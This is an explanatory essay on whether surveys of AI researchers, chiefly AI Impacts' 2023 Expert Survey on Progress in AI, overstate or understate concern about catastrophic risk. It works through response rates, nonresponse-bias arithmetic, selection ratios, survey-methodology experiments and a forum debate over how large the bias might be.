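# Do surveys of AI researchers overstate or understate concern about catastrophic risk?

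## What the surveys report and who is missing from them

For more than a decade, research groups have surveyed artificial intelligence (AI) researchers about when machines might match human abilities and what would follow. Some of the questions are about catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad. In the largest such survey of its time, more than half of the researchers who replied put the chance of such an outcome at 5% or more. But about 85% of the people invited did not reply. They may hold much the same views as those who did, but if they are calmer or more worried, the published figures misdescribe the field.

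That survey was the 2023 wave of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace led all four waves.

### The 2023 survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the method. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published it in October 2025, two years after the fieldwork. Researchers were eligible for an invitation if they had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research, so the surveyors could not pick experts whose opinions they liked.

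The survey team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Messages to 1,607 addresses bounced or failed, which left 18,459 working addresses. The team received 2,778 responses, counting everyone who answered at least one question. Another 492 people opened the questionnaire but answered nothing.

The response rate is the share of invited people who answered, and it depends on who counts as invited and who counts as having answered. Grace and colleagues divide the 2,778 respondents by the number of working addresses and get 15%. Dividing by all 20,066 addresses gives just under 14%, and counting only the 2,650 people who finished lowers that to about 13%. These differences are small, but they can be larger between surveys whose organisers count differently.

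The team used payment and repeated reminders to reach a response rate of even 15%. Before the main mailing, they offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the pilot group that had started without it. They also sent an advance notice and at least four reminders, all within about three weeks in October 2023. The team estimated that the questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The payment and the invitation's wording were both meant to reduce self-selection, by giving researchers with no strong feelings about catastrophe a reason to take part and giving those with strong feelings little warning that the subject would come up.

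A 15% response rate is not unusual for a survey sent to this many people. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, who found a median response rate of 26% across 199 online surveys and a rate of around 10% for those sent to more than 20,000 people. The people who replied may still differ from those who didn't, so the results could be badly skewed even with an ordinary response rate.

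### What the respondents answered

Catastrophe came up in two places. In one question, participants were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

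Later, each participant received one of three more direct questions, assigned at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the first version, the cause was future AI advances. In the second, it was more specifically "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third was the same as the first, with "within the next 100 years" added.

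| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The results page of AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) shows that 57.8% of respondents to the long-run question gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. Here, a concerned researcher is someone who gave that outcome at least 5% or 10%, depending on the case. A concerned researcher can still be an optimist. Grace and colleagues report that 68% of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and that 48% of these optimists gave at least 5% to an extremely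 bad outcome.

In the table, the group asked about extinction through loss of control gave higher figures than the group asked the general question about extinction from AI. This is inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. The groups were random, so the difference comes from the wording or from chance, which is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages. Under all four wordings, though, at least half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more.

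The median probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. However, the share giving such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. In 2022 Grace and colleagues wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at two of the conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people replied, a response rate of 17%. The wider set of venues in 2023 probably does not explain these declines, because participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held much the same opinions as the full sample.

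Grace described the results of the 2024 wave as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which appeared after the 2023 paper was published in the journal. The page gives neither a response rate nor risk estimates for 2024. It does mention that the 2024 wave added a link where people who declined to take part could say why, and that twelve people out of tens of thousands did so.

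Grace and colleagues' review of earlier work includes two surveys by other teams, which asked researchers different questions about catastrophe and got different answers. Zhang and colleagues surveyed ICML and NeurIPS authors in 2019, and 524 of 2,652 replied, about 20%. The median probability respondents gave for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Michael and colleagues surveyed computational linguists in 2022, and 327 of a target population of 6,323 responded, about 5%. Among respondents, 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

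Opinion may also have shifted since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 ESPAI, about 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. The two questions are too different for these figures to show a trend.

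### Missing people, missing answers and wrong answers

Survey researchers call it unit nonresponse when an invited person does not take the survey at all. In the 2023 ESPAI, this was the case for 15,681 of the 18,459 working addresses, including those of people who opened the questionnaire and closed it again.

Item nonresponse occurs when someone who takes part in the survey skips a question or leaves before reaching it. It was rare in 2023, when about 95% of participants reached the end and, on average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary opinion question answered it. Response rates were similar for the risk questions. Of the 2,778 participants, 97% answered the long-run question, and the three extinction questions together drew 2,637 usable answers, or 95%. The hundred-year version drew only 655 answers, mainly because most participants were randomly assigned one of the other two versions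 and never saw it. Item nonresponse was more serious in 2022, when only 73% of participants finished.

Survey answers can also mislead because they are careless or insincere. On the questions about dates, Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 participants whose probabilities fell as time went on, which is logically impossible. Respondents sometimes shade their answers toward what they think others approve of, a tendency known as social desirability bias. A higher response rate would not fix either problem.

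The problem in 2023 therefore lies almost entirely with the people who never started the survey. Grace and colleagues looked up public details for random samples of respondents and nonrespondents. Researchers in industry, highly cited researchers, women and people in Asia were less likely to respond than others. Women's share of respondents was 66% of their share of nonrespondents, and people in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee.

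The gaps for women and for Asia can have only a modest effect on the results, and their effects differ in direction. Women who replied tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of each sample. Respondents with an undergraduate education in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America, so more replies from Asia would probably have raised the extinction figures a little. Outsiders can look up these traits for researchers who didn't reply, but not how much those researchers worry about AI.

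### Why a large sample does not help

Nonresponse bias is the gap between the respondents' result and the result if everyone invited had answered. Suppose a fraction *r* of those invited reply, a share *R* of the respondents are concerned, and a share *M* of the missing people are concerned. The share among everyone invited is then *rR* + (1 − *r*)*M*. Subtracting this from *R* gives the bias:

bias = (1 − *r*) × (*R* − *M*)

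The formula for nonresponse bias includes the fraction of people who did not reply and how far their views differ from the views of those who did. It does not include the number of respondents.

In the 2023 survey, *r* was 15% and *R* was 57.8%. If only 40% of the missing researchers were concerned (an invented value for *M*), the bias would be 0.85 × 17.8, or about 15 percentage points, and the true share among everyone invited would be about 43%. The ordinary margin of error on the 57.8% figure, with 2,704 answers, is about 1.9 points either way. If the mailing list were doubled and people replied at the same rates, the margin of error would shrink to about 1.3 points, but the bias would stay at about 15.

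Margins of error assume that chance alone decided who ended up in the sample, but the invited researchers chose whether to respond. For the same reason, the number of respondents is a poor basis for comparing surveys. University College London's (UCL) 2024 survey reached over 4,000 researchers, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, but AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4%.

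A higher response rate shrinks the first term of the formula but does not always reduce the bias. For example, reminders that mainly bring in more concerned researchers would raise *R* but leave the calmer ones among the nonrespondents.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates how far self-selection can go. It compares the answers of the audience at a public Harvard University event on existential risk from AI with those of the ESPAI respondents on an adapted version of the general extinction question. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. A larger audience would not have brought the two figures closer. Self-selection explains only part of the gap, because the two groups also came from different populations, the wording and answer format differed, and more than two years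 of AI progress separated the surveys.

### What "overstate" means, and what might cause it

A survey overstates concern if its respondents are more concerned than the invited researchers as a whole. The actual level of risk is a separate question. If all 18,459 invited researchers had replied and the median had still been 5%, the survey would have had no nonresponse bias, but the real risk could still be far higher or close to zero. Grace and colleagues note that their participants are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The invited researchers also don't represent the whole profession. Engineers who build AI systems at companies but publish nothing could not have received an invitation, and no correction for nonresponse can account for their views.

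Four distortions come up repeatedly in arguments about these surveys:

- Worried researchers answer eagerly. Someone who thinks AI may end in disaster has a motive to be counted, and may recognise AI Impacts' name on the invitation. This would make the survey overstate concern.
- Sceptics refuse. A researcher who regards talk of extinction as a distraction may not want to lend it a number. This too would make the survey overstate concern, and in the arithmetic it is indistinguishable from eagerness among the worried. It could also happen partway through, when a participant reaches a question about extinction and quits, in which case it would show up as item nonresponse.
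- Senior and industry researchers are too busy. Here the direction depends on what the busy people believe. If they are calmer than the junior academics who reply in their place, the survey overstates concern; if they are more worried, it understates it.
- Respondents say what sounds acceptable. This has to do with the people who did reply, and it can push either way. Where colleagues treat fear of extinction as foolish, a worried researcher may write down a lower number than the one they believe. Where concern has become the responsible thing to express, an unworried researcher may write down a higher one.

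## How much selection it would take to change the result

The formula for nonresponse bias requires the share of concerned people among those who did not reply, which nobody knows. It is easier to judge the selection ratio, which is a concerned researcher's chance of replying divided by an unconcerned researcher's. At a ratio of 1, both groups reply equally often and the published share has no nonresponse bias. The survey overstates concern if the ratio is above 1 and understates it if the ratio is below 1. For any assumed ratio, a short calculation converts the share among respondents into the share among everyone invited.

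### From respondents back to everyone invited

Suppose surveyors invite 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 are concerned and 600 are not. If 20% of the concerned researchers answer and 10% of the others do, the selection ratio is 2. The surveyors receive 80 replies from concerned researchers and 60 from the rest, a response rate of 14%. They report that 57% of respondents are concerned, when the true share among those invited is 40%. To someone who sees only the published results, this survey would look much like the 2023 ESPAI.

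Anyone who knew the ratio of the two response rates could correct the result. The concerned researchers answered at twice the rate of the others, so each of their replies should count half as much. Their 80 replies then count as 40, alongside 60 from the others, so the corrected share of concerned researchers is 40%.

The general case works the same way. Let *N* be the number of people invited, *p* the share of them who are concerned, *r* the response rate of the unconcerned, and *k* the selection ratio, so that concerned researchers respond at the rate *kr*. The surveyors then receive *Npkr* replies from concerned researchers and *N*(1 − *p*)*r* from the others. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of concern among respondents, where *q* is the share of respondents who are concerned:

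*q* / (1 − *q*) = *k* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

*N* and *r* cancel out. Selection multiplies the true odds by *k*, and solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = *q* / (*q* + *k*(1 − *q*))

The same correction will apply to the 2024 wave, whose results AI Impacts has now announced in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

### What the 2023 figures become

The table applies the correction to the 2023 question about long-run outcomes. On that question, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least a 10% chance. The last column shows the response rates that would produce each ratio at the 5% threshold, given an overall response rate of 15%.

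| Selection ratio | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% | Response rates at the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 67% | 48% | 13% of concerned, 19% of others |
| 1 | 58% | 38% | 15% of both |
| 1.37 | 50% | 31% | 17% of concerned, 13% of others |
| 1.5 | 48% | 29% | 18% of concerned, 12% of others |
| 2 | 41% | 23% | 21% of concerned, 11% of others |
| 3 | 31% | 17% | 28% of concerned, 9% of others |

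The median falls below 5% if fewer than half of all researchers would give 5% or more. That happens once *k* exceeds *q* / (1 − *q*), which here is 57.8 / 42.2, or 1.37. With the margin of error on the 57.8%, the threshold is between about 1.3 and 1.5. Response rates of 17% among worried researchers and 13% among sceptics would reach the low end of that range, and a gap of that size could arise without an organised campaign or boycott. The conclusion that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% is therefore fragile. The 10% median on the question about loss of control is more fragile still, because only 51% of that group gave 10% or more, and a ratio of 1.04 would bring it below 10%.

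It would take much more selection to overturn the claim that many researchers see a real risk. With a selection ratio of 3, nearly a third of researchers would still give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and about one in six would give it at least 10%. On the three direct questions about extinction, between 19% and 26% would still answer 10% or more at the same ratio. The ratio would have to be about 12 to reduce the share of researchers at 5% or more to one in ten. At a 15% response rate, that would mean 87% of all concerned researchers answered the survey and only 7% of the others did, and hardly any group of academics answers an unsolicited questionnaire at a rate of 87%.

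A given ratio is a different assumption in each column of shares, because someone who answered 5% counts as concerned in one and unconcerned in the other. Suppose people who put the risk at 10% or more are twice as likely to reply as everyone else. The ratio is then 2 at the 10% threshold but only about 1.5 at the 5% threshold, where the concerned group also includes people who are no more likely to reply than the unconcerned. If only people who put the risk at 10% or more are unusually likely to reply, they would have to be 1.7 times as likely to do so as everyone else before the median fell below 5%.

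### The cluster of answers at 5%

How the median changes also depends on how the answers cluster. About 20% of respondents (57.8% minus 38%) gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them probably wrote exactly 5%, since people favour round numbers. If respondents are ranked from least to most worried, this group runs from about the 42nd to the 62nd percentile, so it includes the median.

AI Impacts reports that the 47.5th-percentile answer to the long-run question was also 5%, as was the 45th-percentile answer to the three extinction questions combined. It uses these figures to show that people who quit partway through could not have moved the median, even if they were all among the least worried. The figures also mean that at least 55% of respondents to the extinction questions answered 5% or more, so the tipping point for that median is a ratio of at least 1.2.

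Because of the cluster, the median can stay the same even when opinion shifts considerably. It was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, although the share of researchers answering 10% or more fell ten percentage points from close to half. For the true 2023 median to be 10%, researchers whose estimate was below 10% would have to have been about 1.6 times as likely to reply as those whose estimate was 10% or more. Slightly less selection, in the opposite direction, would put the true median below 5%.

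If correcting for selection did bring the median below the cluster, the new median would be the answer at about the 36th percentile of respondents with a ratio of 2, or about the 31st with a ratio of 3. This assumes that everyone within the concerned group was equally likely to reply, and that the same was true of the others. Both percentiles fall among answers below 5%, where the most likely round numbers are 1%, 2% and 3%. A median of 2%, like the one Zhang and colleagues found in 2019, would make a much weaker headline than 5%, but it is compatible with 31% or 41% of researchers putting the risk at 5% or more.

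Some respondents who wrote 5% may not have meant it precisely. Grace posted a summary of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and in which many people worry about AI. Joshua Blake commented that many respondents probably use 5% for "small chance, don't know", and he took the reported median as an upper limit on what researchers believe. AI Impacts replies to a stronger version of this worry, that 5% stands for something like one in a million. It argues that a person with such a tiny chance in mind would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. This is a good answer to the stronger version, but some people could still have rounded 2% or 3% up to 5%, and a modest amount of such rounding would make the median unreliable even if everyone had replied.

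### A dispute over the size of the ratio

The main argument in the comments on Grace's post was about nonresponse. On 6 January 2024, a commenter called lilly wrote that they had little reason to change their mind about what AI researchers think based on a survey with a 15% response rate. Lilly argued that many researchers did not seem very concerned about AI risk and so might never have opened the questionnaire. Expert surveys often get few replies, but this did not reassure lilly, because the loaded subject made bias more likely and a typical rate of 26% is well above 15%. The low rate was more worrying still because few other surveys had probably paid respondents as much.

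Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied by asking how large the bias might be. Roughly 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If concerned researchers were three times as likely as others to respond, he estimated, the true share would be about 20% (more exactly, 18%). He called this a significant revision, but probably no larger than the survey's other errors.

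Christiano also found a ratio of 3 implausible, and would have been surprised even by 2. The invitation described a survey about progress in AI, so he saw no obvious way for opinions about risk to have a large effect on who replied. He added that a ratio of 2 would imply a serious "piranha problem", which is statisticians' term for the difficulty of believing that many separate factors each have a large effect on the same behaviour. If a view about something the invitation did not mention could double a person's chance of replying, many other views and traits presumably could too, and they cannot all have effects that large. The largest gaps the surveyors had measured, such as those between academics and people in industry or between junior and senior authors, were factors of about 1.5. Christiano expected a gap of about that size for concern as well, in either direction, so that 40% "might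 really be 30% or 50%".

Grace, too, pointed to the vague invitation, and added that the commenter's impression of what researchers think might itself come from a biased source.

The commenter agreed that the vague invitation was the right choice but did not offer a ratio. They replied that a response rate below about 70% is generally thought to raise concerns about bias, and that leading medical journals ask for more than 60% or 65%. They argued that nobody could rule out bias when the response rate was 15% and there was good reason to suspect it. They thought respondents were probably younger, less well paid, more often academics and more likely to know AI Impacts' earlier surveys than nonrespondents were. The commenter's impression that researchers were unconcerned came from conversations with two friends who were computer science professors. One of them, who was sympathetic to worries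 about AI risk, had said that the survey did not match the views of friends and colleagues in the field.

The commenter is right that the response rate alone rules out almost nothing. If every researcher who did not reply were unconcerned, only 9% of those invited would put the risk at 5% or more, and if they were all concerned, 94% would. But meeting the journals' thresholds would not settle the matter either. If 70% of researchers had replied and given the same answers, the share could still be anywhere from 40% to 70%, which does not establish a majority. Without an estimate of the ratio, the commenter's objection casts doubt on the median, which a small ratio could change, but not on the finding that a substantial minority is concerned.

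The professors' impression is weak evidence too, and it may not conflict with the survey. Many of the concerned respondents were also optimists, who could easily seem unconcerned in conversation.

Christiano's range has a different weakness. He wrote that he had found no research that would help to estimate the effect, and that he was relying on a general sense of how large correlations tend to be. But when only 15% of people reply, even a large selection ratio corresponds to a small correlation. A correlation is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they go together perfectly. In Christiano's example, where 40% of respondents are concerned, a ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a correlation between concern and replying of about 0.08, a ratio of 2 to about 0.15, and a ratio of 3 to about 0.24. By a common rule of thumb in psychology, 0.1 is a small correlation and 0.3 a medium one. The comparison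 is rough, because correlations between yes-or-no traits tend to be low, but it suggests that a ratio of 2 would not be very unusual. The case against such a ratio therefore has to rest mainly on the vagueness of the invitation.

He based the figure of 1.5 on measured gaps. Grace and colleagues found that people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and that authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, which are factors of about 1.6 and 1.4. But people's opinions about AI affect how much they want to be heard on it, and that effect could be larger or smaller than the effect of a job or citation count on how much time they have. AI Impacts provides some direct evidence on the effect of opinion, reporting that respondents who had thought little about the social impact of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%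 on the extinction questions.

Even if Christiano's estimate is right, selection could still have changed the headline figure. A ratio of 1.5 at the 5% threshold would leave 48% of researchers giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and the median would be just below 5%. His claim that selection is probably no worse than the survey's other errors is better supported. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. A selection ratio of 1.7 would produce a gap of that size, although some of the gap may reflect real differences in what the questions asked.

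The two sides came closest to agreeing on how to measure the ratio. The commenter suggested inviting a random 4,000 researchers and offering them $100 instead of $50. If that doubled the response rate, the payments would total about $120,000, less than the roughly $138,000 the commenter thought the 2023 survey had paid. Christiano agreed that a smaller, better-paid sample could be a good way to measure nonresponse bias. If the extra respondents gave the same answers as the rest, that would be evidence for a ratio close to 1. Grace replied that she had tried $100 in 2022 and that, if anything, fewer people had responded. The commenter asked whether the drop was statistically significant and doubted that the money had caused it.

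Christiano also argued that nonresponse distorts comparisons between years less than it distorts the figures for any one year. The formula supports this if the ratio stays the same. With a ratio of 2 in both years, the share of respondents giving at least 10% falls from 32% to 23%, instead of from 48% to 38%. With a ratio of 3, it falls from 24% to 17%. But the ratio may have changed, since the 2022 results drew wide attention and many more participants finished the questionnaire in 2023. If the ratio was one and a half times as large in 2022 as in 2023, the change in who replied could explain the whole decline, without any change in researchers' beliefs.

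## Do worried researchers answer more eagerly?

Researchers who fear what AI may do have a reason to put that fear on record, unlike colleagues who never think about the matter. This could push the selection ratio above 1, but only if some worried researchers guess from the invitation that the survey asks about catastrophe, and reply because they care about the subject when they would otherwise have deleted the email. Someone who would have filled in the questionnaire for the $50 anyway doesn't add to the bias, however worried they are.

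The chain limits how large the ratio can get. Let *g* be the share of concerned researchers who guess the subject, and suppose that those who guess are *m* times as likely to reply as an unconcerned researcher. Suppose also that concerned researchers who do not guess reply at the same rate as unconcerned ones. Averaging over all concerned researchers then gives the selection ratio:

*k* = 1 + *g*(*m* − 1)

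The table shows the response rate the guessers would need to produce each of three ratios in the 2023 survey, given the 5% threshold and the overall response rate of 15%. At a ratio of 1.37, the median would be about to drop below 5%.

| Concerned researchers who guess the subject | Rate needed for a ratio of 1.37 | Rate needed for a ratio of 2 | Rate needed for a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | over 100% | over 100% |
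| 20% | 36% | 64% | over 100% |
| 50% | 22% | 32% | 46% |
| 100% | 17% | 21% | 28% |

Concerned researchers could not reply at three times the rate of others unless more than a fifth of them guessed the survey's subject from the invitation. A much smaller difference in response rates could move the median. If one in five concerned researchers guessed the subject and 36% of those replied, while everyone else replied at 13%, any larger difference would put the true median below the reported one.

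### What the invitation gave away

AI Impacts' main defence is that most recipients could not have guessed that the survey would ask about extinction, because the invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The invitation did link to two earlier surveys, but the abstract of the 2016 paper is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones, and the web page on the 2022 survey mentions extinction only some way down.

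Grace and colleagues are more cautious in their paper. Their emails included some of their names and the affiliations University of Oxford, AI Impacts and University of Bonn, so a recipient who knew the group, or looked it up, could work out what the survey was about. Grace and colleagues add that this was becoming more likely, because the earlier surveys had attracted a lot of publicity and many researchers had already taken one. According to AI Impacts, researchers who work on AI safety often know about the survey and are enthusiastic about it, and a few people wrote in to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited.

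Outside that community, there is little evidence on how many researchers recognised the organisers. In the 2024 wave, four respondents mentioned Grace by her first name in a comment box, and two said they were familiar with her. Few people would volunteer that they recognised an organiser, so the number who did is probably higher. A closing question about what respondents had expected the survey to cover would give a better estimate, though only for the people who replied.

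AI Impacts also argues indirectly that recognition of its name did not inflate the figures. As a small organisation in Berkeley, it should be better known among people who took their first degree in the United States than among those who studied in Europe or Asia, and it is probably better known in industry than in academia. Yet the median answer to the extinction questions was at least 5% in all of these groups, and the highest median, 10%, was among people who had studied in Asia. If name recognition were inflating the figures, the highest median would more likely have come from a group that knew the organisation better. The argument assumes that the groups would otherwise hold similar views, which nobody knows, and many researchers with a first degree from Asia now work in the United States. It still counts somewhat against recognition as a major cause.

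However, worried researchers could be more likely to reply even when the invitation leaves out the word "risk" and nobody guesses that the survey is about it. The future of AI interests some people more than others. Someone who expects machines to transform the world within twenty years is more likely to enjoy answering questions about the future than someone who expects steady improvements in image recognition, and is probably also more likely to worry.

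### How strongly a subject draws people in

Survey researchers use leverage-salience theory to explain why some people respond and others don't. Each feature of a request, such as its subject or the payment, matters more to some people than to others (its leverage) and affects their decision only to the extent that the request makes it prominent (its salience). If the subject affects who takes part, the answers on that subject will be biased. Payment should weaken this effect, because it gives uninterested people a reason to reply.

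Groves, Presser and Dipko tested these predictions in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004). They sent surveys on five topics to samples from five populations with known links to those topics, and varied the payment. People were more likely to take part when the topic interested them, according to the summary of the study in *Respondents’ Preferred Survey Topics* (Gummer, Bartholomäus and Weiß, 2026).

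A later experiment by Groves and others shows how interest in a subject can distort a survey's results. *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error* (2009), by Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues, describes the experiment. The experimenters posted questionnaires to members of the American Birding Association, donors to the World Wildlife Fund and the general public. The letters gave the subject as either birds and bird-watching or the design of indoor shopping malls. The birders replied at much higher rates than the other two groups when the subject was birds. The wildlife donors are a closer parallel to AI researchers, because their interest in the subject varied. Donors who answered the bird version were much more likely than those who answered the shopping-mall version to report having watched birds in the past year.

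An analyst who had only the bird questionnaire would have overestimated how much wildlife donors watch birds. Part of the gap may have come from memory, because the large picture of a bird on the questionnaire's cover could have reminded people of outings they would otherwise have forgotten. The gap was smaller when the letter included $2. Groves and his colleagues varied the stated subject in several experiments, and only this one showed a significant effect.

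The AI survey's invitation was closer to the shopping-mall letter in what it revealed about the subject, and it offered $50. Both facts favour AI Impacts. So does an experiment by McGregor and colleagues, which Gummer and colleagues cite, in which an invitation that left out the political topic got a higher response rate than one that mentioned it. A vague invitation can therefore bring in more people as well as hide the subject from enthusiasts.

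Keusch's *The role of topic interest and topic salience* cites a 1997 finding by Tuten that people's interest in the topic named in an email's subject line strongly affects whether they open the email or delete it. Here too, the vague wording helps reduce bias from people with a cause, but not from people with a general enthusiasm for AI's future.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues set up paid and unpaid pilot groups of about 1,000 addresses each, which could be compared to test the effect of payment. If interest drives replies, the people who answered for nothing should have been more worried than those who answered for money. But the test would be weak. The unpaid group was offered payment within days, so only its earliest replies would count. With 100 replies in each group, the margin of error on the difference between their shares of concerned researchers would be about 14 percentage points,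 so the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

### Trying out logos and affiliations

In 2022 Grace varied the logos and affiliations on the survey invitation. According to AI Impacts, the versions used combinations of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and AI Impacts, or no logo or affiliation. The Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI were well known for their work on catastrophic risk from AI. If worried researchers were looking out for such names, invitations that included them should have received more replies.

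Neither the logos nor the affiliations had a clear effect. Every combination of logos drew a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. Response rates varied more by affiliation. Oxford alone did especially well and Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly, but Grace couldn't make sense of the pattern and attributed it to noise. She describes the trials as "not a careful scientific experiment". To raise the response rate, she sent out tiny batches one after another, changed other parts of the invitation as she went, and concentrated on the versions that seemed promising. She thinks she would have noticed if the MIRI or AI Impacts logo had notably encouraged people to take part.

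She might have noticed a large effect, but a smaller one would be hard to detect in small batches. In a hypothetical batch of 200 invitations, a response rate of 8.5% would mean 17 replies, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

A bigger problem is that a response rate does not show who replied. Suppose half of those invited are worried, and 8.5% of each group reply when there is no logo. If a logo attracts worried researchers and puts off the others, 11% of the worried and 6% of the rest might reply. The overall rate would still be 8.5%, but the selection ratio would rise from 1 to 1.8. Ruling this out would require comparing the answers people gave under each logo.

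Tourangeau and colleagues ran an experiment that could detect such a change. In early 2007, 3,000 members of two commercial web panels answered a questionnaire that covered their views on gun control. A few weeks later, the researchers invited all of them to what looked like an unrelated survey. Each invitation named one of three invented sponsors, chosen at random: a coalition of gun owners, a coalition for victims of gun violence, or a neutral centre for the study of crime. The response rates were 66.0%, 68.2% and 68.0%, respectively.

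Because the researchers already had everyone's opinions, they could also compare people who replied with those who did not. When the gun owners sponsored the survey, 60% of those who replied had earlier favoured gun control over gun rights, compared with 62% of those who did not reply. When the victims' coalition sponsored it, the figures were 59% and 62%. The two sponsors attracted nearly the same mix of people despite being on opposite sides of a bitter dispute. People's habits predicted whether they would reply much better than their opinions did, especially how many survey invitations they had turned down in the past year.

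This is the best evidence that an organiser's name has little effect on who answers, but it comes from people who had signed up to take surveys and had finished one a few weeks earlier. About two thirds of them replied, compared with 15% of AI researchers who receive an unexpected email. Interest or sympathy could therefore have a much larger effect on which researchers answer.

### How many respondents are committed to the subject

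AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to affect the results much. One question asked participants how much they had thought about how smarter-than-human machines would affect society. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, "A great deal", which was illustrated by the example "This has been a particular interest of mine". Presumably nearly every AI safety researcher would choose that answer, so they made up at most roughly 10.3% of respondents.

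In the worst case, these people make up 10.3% of respondents, the upper limit, and all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Excluding them would lower the share of respondents who gave at least 5% from 57.8% to (57.8 − 10.3) / (100 − 10.3), or 53%, and the median would still be 5%. The same calculation lowers the share who gave at least a 10% chance from 38% to 31%. The real effect would be smaller, because people can take a particular interest in very advanced AI without fearing it.

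People with a particular interest in the subject made up 10.3% of respondents, but this does not show how eager they were to reply. If they were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would have made up less than 4% of those invited. The figure does show that most concerned respondents are not specialists, because people with a particular interest can make up at most 18% of the respondents who gave 5% or more. Any selection large enough to change the result has to occur among the other 82%, who have read or talked about the subject but do not focus on it.

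### Respondents who had barely thought about it

AI Impacts' strongest argument is that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median answer on the extinction questions, 5%, as the whole sample. These respondents had given it either "very little" thought (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" ("It has come up in conversation a few times"). AI Impacts reasons that someone who has barely thought about a topic is unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because of it. Such people are also less likely to know the organisers or remember their earlier surveys.

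The median is still 5% after excluding everyone who had given the subject even a moderate amount of thought, including committed activists, so the activists do not account for it.

Restricting the sample to people who have thought little about the subject removes the effect of replying out of long-standing interest, but casual respondents may still differ from casual nonrespondents. For example, two researchers might each have discussed the subject over lunch a few times, with one coming away slightly uneasy and the other thinking it was silly. If only the uneasy one responds to an email about the future of AI progress, the data will omit the other, even though both belong in the "a little" category.

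A modest difference in response rates would be enough to raise the median to 5%. Suppose that 40% of all casual researchers would give a probability of at least 5%, so that their true median is below 5%. If the concerned ones replied at a rate of 19% and the others at 12%, about 51% of the casual respondents would be concerned, and their median would be 5%. Faint unease could explain a gap of that size, although by AI Impacts' reasoning it is too weak a motive to be likely to triple the response rate in this group.

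The comparison also depends on medians, and so many people answer 5% that casual respondents could be clearly less worried than the rest and still have the same median. They are also the people most likely to write 5% to mean "I have no idea", so their agreement with the full sample is little evidence that 5% is a considered opinion.

### Respondents who had thought about it a lot

Grace and colleagues report that respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median answer of 9% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Both groups had a median of 5% on the question about long-run outcomes.

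The increase from 5% to 9% may reflect only a small difference between the groups. Hardly anyone answers 9%, so a median of 9% most likely means that the middle of the group fell just below the many people who answered 10%, and that almost half of the group answered 10% or more. Among all respondents to the three extinction questions, about 47% did.

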